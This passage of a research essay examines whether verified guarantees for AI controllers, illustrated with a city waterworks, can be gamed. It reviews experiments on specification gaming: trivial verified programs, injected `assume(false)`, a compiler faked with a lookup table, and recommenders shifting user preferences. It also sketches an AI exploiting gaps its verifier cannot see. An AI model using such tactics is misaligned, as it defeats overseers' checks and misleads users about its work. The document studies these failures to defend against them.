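| | Through chaotic processes | Through lasting channels |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected influence | Changes which future occurs, but hardly changes the odds | Can change the odds permanently, for better or worse |
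| Steered influence | Needs impossible precision or constant correction | Can change the odds deliberately, even after the AI is off |

A restricted guarantee loses very little by leaving the chaotic effects unbounded, but it loses a great deal by also leaving out the lasting channels, which a powerful AI has the most to gain from using.

Kollin and colleagues discuss "lock-in" events, such as human extinction, after which the future becomes much more predictable. They argue that people may still be clueless about their influence on such events, because attempts to help can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence. If they are right, bracketing could set aside the risks that worry AI safety researchers most.

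### When the AI has the better model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a steerable world can be modelled. Their argument is most convincing for lasting channels, which are predictable because they change slowly. But the AI and the verifier may not have the same model.

Suppose the verifier considers 1,000 maintenance schedules, and its model gives each one a 5% chance of leading the city to sign a 20-year contract that removes human control of the waterworks. That figure is accurate for a schedule picked at random, because 50 of the schedules would certainly lead to the contract and the rest wouldn't. But if the AI knows which 50, it can choose one of them and raise the chance to 100%.

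The verifier can prevent this without matching the AI's predictions if it assumes the worst about anything it can't predict, as a sound model with a set of probabilities already does. But it would then have to allow for a 100% chance of the contract and reject every schedule. A simpler solution is to require separate human approval for any contract that lasts longer than the certificate. The engineers then need only a limit on what can happen, which is usually easier to justify than a forecast.

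Dalrymple's proposal to build the policy inside a model that people understand would also help, because the AI would have less private knowledge to use. Neither approach works for a channel that nobody has thought of. For example, worst-case assumptions can't cover contracts if the verifier's model doesn't include them.

### Listing the channels

The dispute over undirected effects therefore comes down to whether engineers can list the lasting channels in a particular deployment and add them to the macro variables. For the waterworks, the list might begin like this:

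| Lasting channel | How the AI might affect it | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Aquifer | By pumping too much | A minimum level on day 30 |
| Pipes and pumps | By starting pumps too often | A limit on starts |
| Contracts and rules | By advising staff | Human approval for anything that outlasts the certificate |
| Records | By writing logs that train later controllers | Logs that come directly from the sensors |
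| Software | By changing the backup controller or copying itself | No access to other software, and a check of the code on day 30 |
| Staff skills | By leaving operators with nothing to do | Regular days of manual control |

Some of these are terminal conditions, and none of them needs a forecast of every event after day 30.

An experiment could help find channels missing from the list. In a trial of a hundred similar waterworks, a randomly chosen half could use the AI for a month and then return to ordinary control. The trial would change the details of the following year at every waterworks. But if the AI's effects had passed only through chaotic processes, the two groups should have about the same average results a year later. A clear difference would point to a lasting channel.

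With 50 waterworks in each group, the trial would probably detect a difference between the groups that was a little over half the normal variation among waterworks. It could miss smaller effects, rare disasters, and an AI that behaved well during the trial and waited for a better opportunity.

How fully engineers can list an AI's lasting effects depends on what the AI can do. A controller that can only set pumps, valves and chlorine doses has a few kinds of physical effect, and experienced engineers could probably list most of the lasting ones. An AI that also writes to residents, advises managers or edits software can create new routes to lasting effects during the month, so a list that was complete on day 0 might not be complete on day 30.

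## What experiments show about AI systems and incomplete specifications

Engineers may never finish listing what a certificate should cover, so it matters whether AI systems exploit the omissions. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system meets the letter of a specification in a way that defeats its purpose. The most relevant experiments come from formally verified software, where a program can have a valid proof and still be useless.

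### Valid proofs of useless programs

In the programming language Dafny, people write conditions that a program's output must meet, and a built-in verifier tries to prove that the program meets them for every permitted input. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes training a small language model to write such programs by trial and error. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier or 0.1 if it only compiled. An attempt earned nothing if it changed the specification or used known tricks for skipping the proof. On 265 problems not used in training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

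The thesis then examines the model's answers to five of those problems. For one problem, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least zero. The trained model wrote a useless program that always returns zero, with a valid proof that it met the specification. In another problem, the specification contained a helper function that calculates the right answer, and the model simply called it. The thesis counts this as gaming too, because the model avoided working out the algorithm, but a customer would have been happy with the program.

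Five problems are too few to show how common gaming was. A later screening by another AI model kept 1,149 of a larger set of 2,334 tasks. These tasks were not too easy, and their specifications were reasonably faithful and did not give too much away. Training on them reached a held-out reward of only 0.247. Part of the drop in reward must come from removing the easy problems, so it doesn't measure gaming either.

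The tasks came from 12,504 specifications that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues assembled for *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They had inspected a random sample by hand and found a handful of specifications that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition when an AI translated them from another language, and in others the human author had left something out. When training reached one of these weak specifications, the model learned to give the trivial answer. This is a small example of the selection argument. The gap was an omitted requirement, which is the software counterpart of an omitted variable. The gap was unrelated to time, since the proofs had no end date.

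### When an AI can change the question

Gaming becomes much easier if the AI also writes the specification. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that translates programs from the programming language Dafny into a verifiable form of Rust, using its successful translations as examples for the next round. A separate step normally removes bad translations. When the researchers left out this step in a test on 100 programs, a single translation at first contained the statement `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept anything. That translation was then used as an example, and the trick soon spread to the rest. When the researchers blocked it, the system produced trivial specifications and programs that can run forever. Selecting examples by whether they passed the verifier was enough to cause this, without any retraining of the language model.

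Reinforcement learning has the same effect. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that its model collected the verifier's reward by writing weak specifications, so it adds a reward for logically stronger ones. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty specifications, which demand nothing. Without that rule, an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model may learn to prefer empty ones.

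The obvious remedy is to lock the specification before the AI starts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the specification in each submission with the original. A program that verifies only because the AI altered the specification scores lower than an incomplete proof that leaves the specification unchanged. Under these rules, a 35-billion-parameter model went from verifying 56% of held-out tasks based on real bug reports to verifying all of them.

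In each task, the AI had to prove that a small model program behaved correctly and also submit a patch for the real software. At its best, it verified 88.1% of the model programs, and 72.5% of its patches passed the project's own hidden tests. Both figures rose during training, from 76.1% and 59.6%, so there is no sign that the AI improved its proofs at the expense of its repairs. The remaining difference is a world-model problem. Just as real wells can fail when modelled wells do not, a patch can fail for reasons left out of the description of the software that the proof covers.

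### Finding weak specifications

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right, but there are ways to find weak ones. One is to alter examples of correct output and count how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements shared by two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it did not require the result to include all the shared elements, so an empty list always passed. An automatic check found the mistake.

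A water company could do something similar with the records of a good month. Engineers would alter one quantity at a time, for example by halving the aquifer or tripling the number of pump starts, and check whether the altered records still meet the specification. Both of these changes would pass under the three-variable certificate. The method takes little effort, but it reveals gaps only in quantities that somebody thinks to alter.

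Aggarwal and colleagues used a more aggressive check. They gave a language model 32 attempts to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list, and discarded the specification if any attempt passed. Similarly, before a city has an AI look for the cheapest certified pumping plan, it could have another AI look for the most harmful certified plan, though people would still have to recognise the harm. This is probably the most useful idea in this literature for restricted guarantees, because it uses the same search power to find gaps in the specification before anyone relies on the certificate.

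Weak specifications are common even in collections that researchers use as reference material. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) introduces a score that checks whether a specification and its program are equivalent. A specification that also accepts different behaviour fails. In three earlier collections, between 43% and 76% of the examples passed. DafnyBench had the lowest pass rate, but its designers never intended it to test completeness. In a set of 50 programs written by experts, earlier reviewers had questioned 10% of the specifications, and checking the set with the new score revealed another nine examples with an ambiguous specification or faulty code.

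Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a passed verification is worth. Their own system writes a specification, a program and a proof, and rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. Hidden tests still caught faults in programs that it had fully verified:

| Programs in Rust | Fully verified | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic programming problems | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
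| Competition-style problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. But of the 1,316 competition-style programs that passed both the verifier and the tests, only 41% passed further checks, which included whether the specification accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

Vempaty and colleagues report a more extreme result from reproducing another group's method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark, but only 1.9% of those had a proof tied to a named specification. The model was probably following an example in its instructions rather than gaming the verifier. The example had no condition on the output, and about 95% of the accepted programs had none either. A high verification rate can therefore mean very little even when the model isn't trying to exploit the verifier. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and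 colleagues (2026) also conclude that passing a verifier and passing tests measure different things.

### Whether proofs are harder to game than tests

In the November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that feedback from a trusted proof checker is "much harder" for an AI to game than feedback from tests, because a proof has to hold in all cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates his concern about tests. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to a whole operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions also required.

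One agent had to build a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

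No verifier could have proved that the lookup table compiles every program correctly. Dalrymple is right about this kind of gap, where the requirement is clear but the tests cover only some cases. But a proof doesn't help when nobody wrote the requirement down, as the cowbell program shows.

### How often current systems game their tasks

Blatant cheating like the lookup table was rare in SpecBench. Far more often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Much of the gap between visible and hidden scores therefore reflects poor engineering, and Zhao and colleagues overstate how much the agents were exploiting the tests when they call all of it "reward hacking". In either case, a user who sees only the visible score will overestimate how well the software works.

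The difference grew with the size of the task. The largest difference was 21 percentage points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. More search did not reliably reduce the difference, and the worst cases sometimes got worse as the search went on. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the difference from 35 points to 9 on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler.

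Other benchmarks count deliberate exploits. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the exploit rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with several other models below 1%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested small models after reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. On unfamiliar programming problems, 10% to 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheats.

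*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses text games with planted loopholes. In the part of the study that followed models over many games, two of the five never used a loophole. The other three often played several games, with both wins and losses, before they discovered one. Once a model had used a loophole, it almost always used it again. This matters for renewing monthly certificates, because a controller with a clean record for six months may not have found the loophole yet.

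In all these tasks, the gap in the specification was an untested case, a missing requirement or a loophole in the environment. None of the tasks tested for harm that appears after a guarantee has expired.

### Whether stronger systems game more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of varying capability on flawed objectives in simulated settings such as traffic control. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed objective and lower on the real one. In one case, a traffic controller rewarded for average speed learned to keep cars from joining a motorway so that the cars already on it could drive fast. The change was sometimes sudden, which is the finding *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites.

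In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, though no model's gap disappeared. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests. In Thaman's benchmark, the two models with no exploits also completed 86% and 88% of the tasks, higher rates than those of several older models that occasionally used exploits. A model's training may matter more than its capability. Zhao and colleagues summarise Thaman's results as showing that reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

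The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the tasks differ in how well an honest solution can score. Every SpecBench task has a reference program that passes all visible and hidden tests, so a capable enough agent can get full marks honestly, and more capable agents have less need to cheat. In the traffic example, an agent that let cars join the motorway could not reach the same average speed as one that kept them off. The waterworks resembles the traffic case if the AI has to minimise cost. No sustainable plan is as cheap as draining the aquifer, so a more capable planner would only find the plan to drain it more reliably.

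A low exploit rate also mainly shows that a model avoids behaviour it can recognise as cheating. Taking cheap water from a well that the specification doesn't mention may not look like cheating. Current models' low rates are encouraging for sabotaged tests and planted loopholes, but they are weak evidence of how models treat variables that the specification omits.

### Evidence about effects over time

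The evidence on time horizons is older and comes mostly from simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a learner scored only on immediate results would still try to influence its own future inputs. In their basic test, a learner could give up some reward now to get more at the next step, which a learner maximizing only immediate reward should never do. Some learners did it anyway, particularly when an outer training process compared several of them over longer periods and copied the more successful ones. That process selected for longer-term results even though each learner was scored only on immediate ones.

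A city could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose a controller can give up one point of performance each month to make residents' demand more predictable, which earns it three points the next month. A controller that does this every month loses 12 points over the year and gains 33. Scoring each month separately should discourage this, but if the water company runs several controllers and keeps the one with the best yearly record, it will choose one that influences residents, even though every certificate and score covered only 30 days.

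Krueger and colleagues addressed this by moving the learners between environments, so that a learner did not benefit from the changes it had caused. A company with several similar waterworks could rotate its controllers in the same way, or judge each controller only on months that began under a different controller.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied recommender systems, which choose what people see online, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A system rewarded for long-term engagement can earn more reward by changing users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The researchers used records of past behaviour to train a model of how preferences change, then used it to predict a new recommender's effect before deployment. In simulations, a recommender penalised for shifting preferences away from those considered safe, such as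 the ones users would have developed naturally, avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. The gap in the specification involved both time and an omitted variable, since the reward ignored what happened to users' preferences.

The MONA experiments described earlier also suggest that the training horizon matters. But the users in both recommender studies were simulated, and none of these systems had to pass a verifier. The experiments show that an AI scored over a short period can still have long-lasting influence, but not how often this would happen with a certified controller.

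### Watching the hidden score

Researchers need a setting where they can calculate the true result to measure what an optimiser does to something outside its score. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built one from rules for deciding whether to allow an AI agent's request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool the agent would use. Only 124,416 combinations are possible, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. A language model had to explain decisions by citing those features and no others.

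The researchers trained the model against flawed checkers while an exact checker scored the same answers in the background. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it couldn't detect unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite about eight features when three were enough. Its score from the flawed checker reached 0.940, while its score from the exact checker fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact checker's score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871.

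Another checker was only coarse, treating some related features as interchangeable, much as a macro variable ignores detail. The true score still rose, to 0.84 in one run and 0.81 in another, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 using the exact checker. Arunkumar and colleagues call this kind of gap harmless, although the 0.10 difference in the second run leaves some doubt.

Before any training, the coarse checker gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations in about 3% of pairs, and the checker that missed padding did so in 21%. This suggests that leaving out detail is dangerous only when it lets a worse plan get a better score. A city could measure how often this happens by having a hydrologist compare pairs of certified plans and counting the pairs in which the cheaper plan is worse.

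In the padding experiment, the damage appeared in all ten repeat runs and was statistically clear in seven, though its size varied. The models had only about four billion parameters, and the task was narrow. The specification again omitted a variable rather than a period of time.

### A decisive test

None of these experiments tests a strong planner against a world model, specification and verifier combined. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that planning can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A sound verifier should prevent that for the variables it covers. Experiments still need to test whether the planner's search shifts the harm to whatever the verifier does not cover.

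The experiment could use a detailed simulation of a city, including its aquifer, pipes and residents. The verifier would use a simpler, sound model and issue the usual 30-day certificate. The planner would receive only the cost of each plan and whether it passed. The certificate would stay fixed while the planner compared 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 passing plans, and the experiment would be repeated with more capable planners. On day 31, the same standard controller would take over in every run, so that any later differences came from the first month, and the simulation would continue for ten years.

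If one passing plan in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, the share of runs that end in harm should rise from 0.1% to about 1%, 10% and 63% when the harmful plans are the cheapest, and stay flat when they are not. About a thousand runs at each level would be enough to tell 0.1% from 1%. The place where harm appears would show what to repair:

| What happens as the search grows | Likely cause |
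|---|---|
| Listed variables fail before day 30 more often than the certificate allows | The world model is not sound |
| Listed variables fail only after day 30 | The certificate needs a terminal condition or a longer horizon |
| Omitted variables suffer before day 30 | The specification needs more variables |
| Hidden harm stays flat | Harmful plans score no better, or the planner cannot find them |

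Some runs should give the planner a full model of the aquifer and the residents, and others should leave both out. If harm rises in both sets of runs, the planner is causing it as a side effect of saving money. If harm rises much more with the full model, the planner is using that information, and limiting it would help. Other runs could add a terminal condition, a capped score or a daily review by an overseer to test which of them reduces the rise in harm.

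A rise in hidden harm would be strong evidence against relying on the certificate alone. Finding that hidden harm stayed flat would be weaker evidence in the certificate's favour, because a simulation contains only the lasting effects its builders thought of, and a capable planner might recognise that it was in a simulation.

Researchers could run a smaller version now with verified software. They would take a program specification they trust, hide one of its conditions from both the AI and the verifier, and ask the AI for the fastest program that passes verification. They would then measure how often the fastest program breaks the hidden condition as the AI compares more programs. To test the time horizon, they could specify a web server's behaviour for only its first 1,000 requests. A program that never frees memory may be slightly faster and pass verification, then crash at request 50,000.
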